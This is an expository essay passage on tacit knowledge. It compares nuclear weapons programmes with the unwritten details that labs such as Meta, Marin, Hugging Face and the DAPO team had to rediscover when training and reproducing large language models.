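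### Many specialties and a slower programme

The sociologist Benjamin Sims has criticised MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of where bomb-building knowledge lies, arguing that it is spread over many specialties and includes knowing how to work across them. On this view, a country could recruit an outstanding designer and still lack most of the knowledge it needed, including the habits that let a designer, a metallurgist and an electrical engineer solve a problem together.

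The British project fits his description well. *First Waltz* traces the work to scientists, government aircraft engineers and private firms, including a locomotive builder and a maker of hot-water bottles. Because of secrecy, people were often expert in one aspect of the bomb and knew nothing about the rest. Some still shared what they knew up and down the supply chain, without always realising how it would be used. Scientists did much of the engineering design. An official assessment found the result sound in principle but unpolished, so the parts had to be improved, which was slow and expensive.

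MacKenzie and Spinardi partly anticipated Sims. They describe the first American bombs as products of a complex organisation and note that every well-documented programme needed a large staff. They also cite Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer who once argued that a small group could make a crude weapon from readily available equipment. Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis, concluding that even a crude weapon would need specialists from several distinct fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi still do not rule out a quick, low-skill route, because nobody is known to have tried one.

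Buying equipment replaces some of this expertise. Iraq bought specialised machines from several Western countries, searched the open literature thoroughly and had ample computing power, but its programme began in the mid-1970s and had not produced a bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise Iraq's shortage of skilled people. Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, however, so the Iraqi case, like the Soviet one, doesn't isolate the effect of missing expertise.

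An example from Iran shows how far one missing detail can set a programme back. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that Iranian engineers had plenty of information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but theirs kept destroying themselves. The engineers eventually traced the problem to the way technicians handled the parts during assembly. Carrigan estimates that they lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work. An experienced visitor might have noticed the mistake on the first day, but the engineers found it without one. A programme that meets dozens of such problems could lose years, especially if each problem shows up only after the previous one is fixed.

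Countries can also acquire much of the necessary skill outside a bomb programme. Dennis notes that many American physicists of the 1930s had already learned to solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults in electronics by building amateur radios when they were growing up. Carrigan found that successful programmes sent their own scientists abroad for training, often in civilian nuclear energy, then brought them home, and almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Five South African laboratory heads, for instance, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A policy that kept former Soviet weapons scientists from emigrating did not stop foreign students from coming to Russia, and Carrigan notes that Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003.

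Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". He expects a programme without it to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The delay can give diplomacy or economic pressure time to work, but he thinks a country with the money, a civilian nuclear industry and a firm decision to build a bomb will be hard to stop, as North Korea was.

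## How much of deep learning is craft rather than written science?

In deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, researchers can train the same network twice, change one detail and measure the difference. Historians can't rerun the Soviet bomb programme with the plutonium ready a year earlier, so they struggle to separate missing skill from missing material. Several deep learning teams have tested details that papers left out or mentioned only in passing.

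### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, received the "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017).

His co-author Ben Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, soon explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Recht, 2017) that they had used "alchemy" to mean a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. They complained that experiments had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments to explain puzzling systems, as experimental physicists do. They also asked for simple theorems, but cared more about better experiments than about more mathematics.

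One of the talk's examples was a network that stopped training after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague then found that the new rounding had changed a setting of Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, from 0.999 to 1, which made the software divide by zero. Recht conceded that this was an ordinary bug. He also argued, more convincingly, that researchers adjust their network designs until the usual training algorithms work on them, so a faster algorithm can give worse results on the same design. Someone who copies one part of such a system without the others may gain nothing.

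Yann LeCun of Facebook called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as when the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought the charge was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years when nobody could guarantee that training would converge, although in practice it did. A critic named Gilbert, quoted in VentureBeat, objected that engineers normally build on natural science they already understand, as when they design a dam. The objection is fair for dams, but the history of the steam engine supports LeCun's argument.

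In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were useful and said the real problem was teaching. He thought LeCun had probably become so good at building models by running more experiments than almost anyone else, and that the results looked like magic to a newcomer. He wanted people with this skill to pass it on through simple experiments. The skill he described fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, but Rahimi was more hopeful than Polanyi that experts could put much of it into words.

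He and several colleagues made more specific proposals in 2018. They suggested ablation experiments, which remove one part of an algorithm at a time, and basic "sanity tests" on the results, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. Ablation is now routine. Researchers have since run many of the controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht asked for, so the dispute can now draw on experimental evidence instead of analogies with telescopes.

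### What the PPO paper left out

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. An adjustment that is too large can ruin the policy, so an earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), limits how much each update can change the policy. Researchers at OpenAI designed PPO in 2017 to do this with less computation.

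For each action, PPO computes a ratio ρ, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It also estimates the action's advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. It then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, the program gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 percent likelier in one update. People generally credited this clipping for PPO's better results.

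In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the paper that introduced the PPO algorithm with OpenAI's code for it. The code contained nine details that the paper omitted or barely described, such as dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread, choosing the network's starting weights in a particular way and sometimes lowering the learning rate during training. They then ran PPO and an older algorithm, TRPO, with and without such details on three simulated robots, training at least 80 programs for each average in their table.

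| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Standard PPO outscores plain TRPO by 501 points on the walking robot, but without its implementation details it scores 56 points below TRPO. Removing the details also cuts PPO's lead from 470 points to 99 on the hopping robot and from 220 to 88 on the humanoid. Adding details to TRPO closes about half the gap with standard PPO on the walker and most of it on the hopper, and puts TRPO ahead on the humanoid. TRPO's lead on the humanoid may partly reflect extra tuning, because the researchers searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set. They also tested PPO with its details but without clipping, and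 on all three robots it beat PPO with clipping but without the details.

The details missing from the PPO paper were in OpenAI's public code. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) links each detail to the line of code that implements it. One is a small constant in Adam, which OpenAI set to 0.00001 where a common software library uses 0.00000001. The PPO paper does not mention this constant, and the code does not offer it as an option. Results also varied between versions of the code. Reported scores on the Atari game Breakout were about 275, 114 and 409 for three successive versions, so two people could both use official PPO and get very different results.

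Some of the 37 details hardly matter. For example, another team found that how the program rescales its advantage estimates made little difference. But a newcomer can't tell from the code which details matter, so the safe course is to copy them all, as the Japanese cyclotron builders copied Berkeley's makeshift repairs.

The problem also affects language models, because developers have used PPO to train them on human feedback. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) examines the code for OpenAI's first paper on the technique, published in 2019, and identifies important details that people often overlook. Someone with only the paper would have to rediscover such details, all of which are in the code.

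### Two laws for spending the same budget

Reinforcement learning is known to be unreliable, so small choices may matter less elsewhere than they do in PPO. Pretraining is less sensitive to them in some ways. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that changing a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected its loss. But other small choices in the same study led them to a consequential mistake.

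Kaplan's team studied how a developer should divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. If a model has N parameters (essentially its weights) and trains on D tokens, the computation C is roughly 6ND. The team trained many small models and fitted a curve in which the best N grows in proportion to C to the power *a*, so the best D must grow in proportion to C to the power 1 − *a*. They found that *a* was 0.73.

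Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated it again from more than 400 models. Their three methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and now has ten times the computation. Under Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, it would make the model 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times larger and use 10^0.27, or about 1.9, times as much text, giving 5.4 billion parameters and 37 billion tokens. Under an exponent of 0.50, it would increase both about 3.2 times, to 3.2 billion parameters and 63 billion tokens. The gap widens as computation increases. With a thousand times the computation, the model would be 155 times larger under the first exponent and 32 times larger under the second.

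Hoffmann's team tested their rule at full size by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same computation as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and took less computation to run. Kaplan's law had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so for about two years developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

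The third of Hoffmann's methods shows where the exponent comes from. It models the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and the other two terms fall as the model and the dataset grow. Minimising L for a fixed budget gives *a* = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, *a* is one half and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. For Chinchilla the ratio was 20. Even this paper contained a small slip, since a later reanalysis that corrected the fitting changed the 0.46 to 0.51.

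### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, even short ones. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the gap. The team reproduced Kaplan's procedure and then corrected one choice after another, in more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

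They started from the exponent of 0.88 in Kaplan's unadjusted data, which Kaplan's team had reduced to 0.73 to allow for a batch size that was too large. The table gives the results on the dataset most like Kaplan's and the advice each exponent implies for a tenfold larger budget. The corrections accumulate down the table, except that the last version keeps the learning rate constant after warmup.

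| Version of the experiment | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size | Growth in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 | 7.3 times | 1.4 times |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 5.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 4.0 times | 2.5 times |
| Learning rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Optimizer tuned, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 3.3 times | 3.0 times |

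The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal values into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This layer makes up a larger share of smaller models. Kaplan's method left it out, so it understated the computation by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. This made the small models look even smaller than they were, so the best model size seemed to grow faster than it did.

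During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's team used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or nearly 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. On a small compute budget, the best moment to stop training a small model came during warmup or soon after it. These models needed extra text to get past warmup, so the smallest budgets seemed to require a lot of text and larger ones only a little more.

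The batch size was also fixed, at about half a million tokens. The small models went through so few batches that their weights were adjusted only a few hundred times. For each model size, Porian's team chose the batch size, the learning rate and the Adam setting from Rahimi's example, which controls how much the algorithm smooths its adjustments. The exponent on a second dataset was then 0.497.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They took Hoffmann's formula for the loss, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used, which gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. However, they were explaining the adjusted figure of 0.73 and did not consider warmup, and their training runs used models with fewer than 5 million parameters. Both teams agree that the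 learning rate schedule mattered little compared with parameter counting.

Kaplan's team published all three choices and explained that leaving out some of the parameters gave cleaner curves, so this was not a case of tacit knowledge. Nobody seems to have known that the choices distorted the result, so a thief who copied the team's files in 2020 would have copied the mistake too. Hoffmann's team got a better result without fully knowing why, like the laser builders whose transformer happened to have the right inductance. Researchers took two years to correct the law and another two to explain the error, even though both teams had published their work.

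### Turning lore into method

Some experts have since written down how they avoid such mistakes. In 2023 a group made up mostly of Google researchers published the Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, a free guide to choosing hyperparameters. It recommends small, planned rounds of experiments, each with a stated goal. In each round, the experimenter sorts the hyperparameters into three groups. She measures the effect of the "scientific" ones, retunes the "nuisance" ones so that each comparison is fair, and keeps the "fixed" ones the same. In these terms, Kaplan's team fixed the warmup and the batch size when they should have treated them as nuisances. With the guide, they could have known to check, but experimenters can't tune everything, and choosing what to fix still takes experience.

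A technique called maximal update parametrization, or muP, replaces some of this tuning with a formula. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one because the two differ in width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. In a wide layer, each output is a sum over many inputs. The random starting weights partly cancel out in this sum, but the changes made by training tend to go in the same direction and add up. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore change a wide network's outputs too much.

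Yang and colleagues introduced muP in 2021. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes a version that makes the learning rate of the hidden layers, those between input and output, inversely proportional to their width and also scales their starting weights. Each update then changes the weights by about the same proportion at any width. For example, if a team finds the best learning rate for a network 256 values wide and then wants to train one 8,192 values wide, which is 32 times wider, it divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 32 instead of searching again.

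The theory came later, as LeCun would have expected. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that as a network gets wider, the best base learning rate approaches a constant above zero with muP's scaling, but shifts towards zero with the standard settings. The proof covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

In practice, muP also seems to depend on the form of weight decay, a detail its users had thought secondary. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step to keep them from growing too large. The usual version multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. An "independent" version multiplies it by 1 − λ. Because muP lowers η in wider networks, it also weakens the usual decay there, but not the independent version.

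*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) compared the two versions of weight decay on networks with up to 1 billion parameters. The assumptions behind muP stopped holding soon after training began. In longer runs, the learning rate carried over well from small networks to large ones only with independent decay, which counteracted muP's own scaling later in training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research that found muP helps mainly early in training unless the developer adjusts the weight decay. A written recipe that gives the strength of the decay but not the version would therefore omit a detail the method needs to work.

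The formula also needs new work when the design changes. Researchers have extended muP to other architectures and training algorithms, but a laboratory whose design falls outside this work has to derive the scaling itself or go back to trial and error.

### Which small experiments to trust

Small training runs can give the wrong ranking of possible improvements. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each greatly reduced the loss of models trained with little compute, but barely helped models trained with more. Lowering the learning rate during training became more useful as compute increased. A team that judged the three changes by its smallest runs could have dropped the one that would help most at full size.

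Porian's team suggest checking whether the loss follows a smooth and predictable trend across model sizes, as it should if the settings are good at every size. They used their trend to choose the settings for a larger model, trained it once, and got the loss they expected. But a smooth trend doesn't prove that the settings are good. Kaplan's team reported an almost perfect trend, even though their procedure made the small models perform worse than they should have and also undercounted the computation, because the two errors nearly cancelled out.

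Developers also care about more than loss. Most of the abilities that a language model shows without further training do not appear in models this small, and Porian's team call predicting them from small experiments an important open problem. Even when a scaling law is correct, developers have reasons to depart from it. Many now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run once it has users, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. They can't use the scaling law to decide how far to go, because that depends on how much they expect people to use the model.

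Porian's experiments give a rough idea of how much computation experience can save. The team used about 2 × 10^20 arithmetic operations to search for good settings. They later judged that they could have found similar settings with about a fourteenth of that by using only models of up to 57 million parameters and a simple rule for the Adam setting. Someone who had already done the work would have known to start there. The team included this advice in their paper, so a reader can now save the same computation without doing the search or hiring anyone who did.

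## What do open attempts to reproduce large language models reveal?

Porian and colleagues published advice on a handful of settings. A team that trains a whole model from other people's papers also has to get everything else right, from the order of the data to the machines that store it. A few teams have done this and published records of what went wrong. Their records are a rough test of how complete the written instructions were, because anything a team had to work out for itself was either missing from the papers or in a paper it had ignored.

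### Meta's attempt to match GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a 2020 paper but did not release its weights. In November 2021 a team at Meta began training OPT-175B, a model of the same size that it hoped would roughly match GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* that they largely copied GPT-3's design and hyperparameters, partly to avoid unstable training.

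Meta trained OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce GPT-3, on 992 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Over two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Each time, they paused training, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Because they took more than 100 machines out of service, they estimated that the software had restarted the run at least another 70 times on its own. *OPT-175B*, a technical note on the run, calculates that training was under way for only 52 to 59 percent of the time. The team behind BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size, lost only one or two GPUs a week, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Failure rates differ so much between clusters that Meta could hardly have predicted its own from a paper about GPT-3.

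The loss also diverged several times, climbing instead of falling. The engineers could rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, but they had to choose the right checkpoint. They noticed two warning signs, a collapse in the loss scalar (a number by which the software multiplies very small values to stop them rounding to zero) and a jump in the values coming out of the network's last layer. They therefore restarted from points where the scalar was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's values fell. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but training stalled and they switched back. By the end, the learning rate had changed irregularly, in ways nobody had planned.

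Meta's OPT-175B came close to GPT-3's performance. Without worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, while results on another three were unpredictable for both families of models. With worked examples, it lagged somewhat on average. Differences in testing may explain some of the gap, because the team could not reproduce one of GPT-3's published scores even when it ran OpenAI's own model. The team also had relevant experience, since Meta had already released several smaller language models and a very large mixture-of-experts model.

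Meta later automated most restarts. When it trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 newer GPUs, the run failed 419 times in 54 days, and software handled 99 percent of the recoveries, according to slides from sam.onl (2026).

### OLMo's warnings and Marin's mistakes

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook so that other researchers could build on the work more easily. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, has gone further by publishing the training data, code, checkpoints and logs for its OLMo models. When the first OLMo model appeared, most developers who shared a model released only the weights and the code to run it, according to *OLMo* (2024).

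Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Olmo 3* that training and evaluating their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. Renting the GPUs for that long would cost $2.75 million. This includes crashes and restarts, but is largely the cost of applying a recipe the team had already chosen.

Choosing the recipe was harder because small trial models scored no better than chance on some tests, and their differences on others were too small to distinguish from noise. The team pooled the results of related tests and devised substitute measures that could detect progress in small models. It also dropped the noisiest tests or added questions to them. The previous report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), has a chapter on keeping pretraining stable, including a section on text that repeats the same few tokens.

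Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its experiments, usually with a discussion page, a log and a one-line conclusion. One entry in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* covers z-loss, a small penalty that keeps some of the network's outputs from growing too large. Its conclusion reads "seems not harmful. We'll use it." Papers rarely record how a team made such a small choice.

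In 2025 the Marin team tried to train a model with 32 billion parameters using its recipe for one with 8 billion. According to Marin's retrospective, the larger model's loss kept jumping and recovering. Some online observers said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. After about 56,000 training steps, the team put a tighter limit on the gradients, which determine how far the weights move. It later capped unusually large updates, then skipped them on a tip from Luca Soldaini of the OLMo team. By 80,000 steps, none of these measures could control the spikes. The team rebuilt the optimizer's internal records and tried a different optimizer, but neither fix lasted.

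The team finally turned to QK-Norm, which rescales two sets of numbers in the attention calculation to keep them from growing out of control. After the team moved the existing weights into a design with QK-Norm, the spikes disappeared. The loss rose at first and took about 10 billion tokens of training to recover.

Published reports from the OLMo team and Google DeepMind had already suggested that QK-Norm prevents spikes. The Marin team had considered it but decided against it because the 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it. Llama 3's developers also seem to have trained much larger models without it, perhaps because they had found better settings. The Marin team could learn from the published reports that QK-Norm could help, but not whether this particular model needed it.

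Two more mistakes spoiled the cooldown, the last phase of training, in which the learning rate is lowered and better data is usually added. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model, but it did much better when the questions were formatted differently. The team found that GSM8K test questions had entered the training data through a package of mathematics texts. It had already changed its software to exclude them, but an old copy was still stored on the cluster. Training on test questions normally raises a score, but the standard test had tags around each calculation that the training copies lacked, and the team believes these unfamiliar tags lowered the score.

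The other mistake was in the shuffling. For a dataset of N blocks, the software took the block numbered

(ax + b) mod N

at step x, where a has no factor in common with N. This uses every block exactly once and needs no stored list, but it mixes the data badly if a is small. With N = 1,000, a = 3 and b = 0, for example, training starts with blocks 0, 3, 6 and 9, which may all come from the same source. The team became suspicious when the training loss moved to a new level late in the cooldown while the loss on held-out text stayed the same. It switched to a method that mixes more thoroughly, replaced the mathematics data and ran the whole cooldown again.

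The discarded attempt had used 1.07 trillion tokens, and the finished model used 6.44 trillion. It averaged 65.2 over 19 tests, ahead of the OLMo 2 model of the same size (63.2) and behind Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (68.1), which has public weights but no public training data.

### How SmolLM3 lost a trillion tokens

In July 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, released SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model it had trained on 11 trillion tokens with 384 GPUs. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company describes how the run went wrong and complains that published reports "only show what worked".

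Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The slowdowns coincided with delays in reading from disk. The shared storage system was nearly full and had started moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset to slower storage, so the engineers copied the data onto each machine. Training still slowed occasionally. The engineers reproduced these drops in speed on a single machine, which ruled out a fault in the cluster, and then found that the drops became smaller when they set the software to plan a shorter run. The data-loading program was building an index that grew with the number of steps, and none of the trials had been long enough to expose the problem.

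One team swapped in the data loader from an earlier project, and the loss became noisier. They had once had a bug that looked similar, so they checked how the loader ordered the data. It was reading long documents straight through, so one poor file of computer code could fill a whole batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour. Someone who hadn't seen the earlier bug might have spent days investigating the learning rate.

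The most expensive fault was not visible in the loss. After 1 trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on tests than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had done at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had little more than half as many parameters. The engineers could make this comparison because Hugging Face had kept SmolLM2's checkpoints. One of the few things they had not tested was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs. They trained a smaller model with and without it, and the version with it was consistently worse. Each GPU was using the same random seed to choose its starting weights, so the pieces of a layer started out correlated instead of independent. The engineers fixed this by adding each GPU's number to its seed.

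They found the cause within a day of noticing the gap, but had to start training again. The restart and debugging took 46,080 GPU hours, about a tenth of the project's total of 437,760. The main run took 276,480, and more than 100 trial experiments took most of the rest. Earlier trials had not revealed the fault because all the 3-billion-parameter versions had it, so it didn't show up when they were compared with each other.

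At least one piece of published advice did not work for the Hugging Face team. An earlier paper had recommended that code make up a quarter of the training text, because code seemed to improve reasoning in general. In the team's trials, that much code lowered scores on English tests, and the team settled on 10 percent.

### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a report on R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The report gave the algorithm and many results, and several groups immediately tried to repeat its reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented attempt, which came in March from a team at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

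DeepSeek had also applied its method to an existing base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reported a score of 47 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Yu's team used the same base model and basic algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and scored 30 percent.

GRPO is a variant of PPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, here 16, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Each answer's advantage is

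A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the better answers more likely, with the same kind of clipping limits as PPO.

Yu's team made five changes, each on top of the ones before.

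| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off for length | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise long answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50 |

Two of the changes deal with overlong answers. The software normally cuts off an answer at a maximum length and penalizes it, even if the reasoning so far was sound. Leaving these answers out of training added six points. The team then introduced a penalty that grows steadily from zero at 16,384 tokens to one point of reward at 20,480.

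The standard clipping limit held back unusual ideas by restricting how much an unlikely token's probability could rise in one update. A token at 1 percent could rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent could rise almost to certainty. The model therefore became repetitive and stopped exploring. Yu's team raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.8.

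Standard GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer then counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so training penalizes long, rambling answers only lightly. Weighting all tokens equally raised the score by only one point but made training steadier.

The last change made the most difference. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. As the model improves, more of each batch is wasted this way. The team discarded these questions and drew new ones until the batch was full. The team's model passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps.

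*DAPO* attributes the original gap to details that DeepSeek concealed, but later says only that details "may have been omitted". The experiment can't show which claim is right. Yu's team used its own set of 17,000 problems, so the data could account for some of the 17 missing points, and DeepSeek may have closed the gap by other means. The final lead of three points equals about one problem on a 30-problem contest. But the experiment does show that an experienced and well-equipped team had replaced the missing part about two months after DeepSeek's report. The team's method worked at least as well on this test, and the team published its code and data.

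Ettinger and colleagues doubt such reproductions for a different reason. Most start from open-weight models whose developers do not reveal the training data, which may include the test questions. In some of these models, random rewards have raised scores as much as correct ones, and in others a better prompt format has helped more than reinforcement learning. Yu's team and DeepSeek used the same base model, so such contamination would not explain the gap between their first scores, but it could have made both methods look better than they are.

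The Olmo team used training data it could inspect. Its Olmo 3.1 Think model scored 80.6 on the same contest, compared with 4.6 for the OLMo 2 model of the same size. Reinforcement learning does not explain the whole gain, since the team first trained the model on synthetic examples of long reasoning.

### Withheld, thought minor or not understood

The table sorts some of the things these teams had to find out by the likeliest reason that earlier papers did not tell them.

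| What the team had to find out | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|
| How DeepSeek got from its basic algorithm to 47 on AIME | Withheld |
| Which texts the Qwen models learned from | Withheld |
| How to recover from dozens of hardware failures | Thought too minor |
| How thoroughly to shuffle the data | Thought too minor |
| Why the loss of a large model spikes | Not understood |
| How much code to include in the data | Not understood |
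| That an old copy of the data contained test questions | The team's own error |
| That every GPU had the same random seed | The team's own error |

The labels are partly guesswork, since authors seldom explain why they leave out a detail. DeepSeek may have thought its handling of overlong answers too dull to describe. Hugging Face admits that nobody fully understands why training becomes unstable, so the label for that case is more reliable. *DAPO* similarly acknowledges that in reinforcement learning, changes that researchers have good reason to expect will help often do something else.

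A thief who copies a laboratory's internal files will probably find what it withheld from its papers, and may also find details it thought too minor to publish, if they are in the code. If the laboratory doesn't understand a problem, its files may still contain settings that happen to avoid it. Those settings will work for the thief until he changes the model's size or its data, as the Marin team did.

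The teams' own errors are awkward cases because no recipe could have listed them. Even DeepSeek's complete files would not have warned Hugging Face about a fault in Hugging Face's software. Experience helps mainly by shortening the search for such errors, as it did with the noisy loss. Records also help. Without SmolLM2's checkpoints for comparison, the engineers might have finished training SmolLM3 without learning that it should have been better.

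### Can a small team manage?

The projects could absorb the errors whose compute use was measured. About one in seven of all the tokens Marin processed went to a cooldown that was discarded, and about a tenth of SmolLM3's GPU hours went to a restart and debugging. These figures exclude staff time.

The teams were also small. The Marin team trained its 32-billion-parameter model "while mostly working on other Marin projects", according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. If this work required a lot of unwritten knowledge, teams this small should have failed more often or taken years.

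But I doubt they show that the unwritten part is small. A team of three can have a lot of experience, and Hugging Face's engineers had already trained several generations of models. The same guide calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline", in which teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one a year. Marin didn't work from documents alone either. Its retrospective thanks six people by name for advice on the loss spikes, including Alec Radford, the first author of OpenAI's papers on its first two GPT models. The laser builders got the same kind of help when they telephoned a working laboratory.

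Failures are also underreported. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that complete logbooks appear only "on rare occasions", and a team that gives up has little reason to publish one. Marin has started to guard against this by announcing predictions before training. In 2026 it predicted the final loss of a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, and the model did slightly better than predicted (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). This suggests that the team can now forecast some large runs from small ones, though one success can't show how many unannounced attempts fail.

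A bigger gap in the evidence is that open attempts are smaller than the training runs at leading laboratories. Olmo 3 used 1,024 GPUs, and the largest Llama 3 model used 16 times as many. Marin's trouble with loss spikes began when it moved from 8 billion parameters to 32 billion. Leading laboratories may meet problems at their sizes that no open team has been able to document.

Below that scale, each published account makes the next attempt easier. *From Base to Reasoning Model*, by the AI company Pluralis, reports that one researcher with a single machine reproduced the main stages of post-training within weeks. The recipe came mostly from SmolLM3, whose developers had already made many of the mistakes and published them.

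## How much know-how do code and internal tools carry?

Hugging Face's engineers fixed the fault that had lost them a trillion tokens of training by adding each GPU's number to its random seed. Anyone who runs the corrected software avoids the fault, even if they have never heard of it. AI developers make many small repairs like this, and a rival who copies their code gets the benefit of all of them. But changing code takes more understanding than running it, and a rival with different chips and data will probably have to change it.

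### What ends up in the code

A codebase holds many decisions that nobody has described anywhere else. Some are default settings, like the small constant in OpenAI's version of Adam that is missing from the PPO paper. Others are filters that drop unsuitable documents from the training data, or numerical fixes such as running one sensitive calculation at higher precision. Engineers often write an automated test after something breaks, so the tests partly record past failures. Scripts for recovering from hardware failures contain rules for when to restart a run or remove a machine. Many teams also keep the settings, logs and checkpoints of old experiments, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM2.

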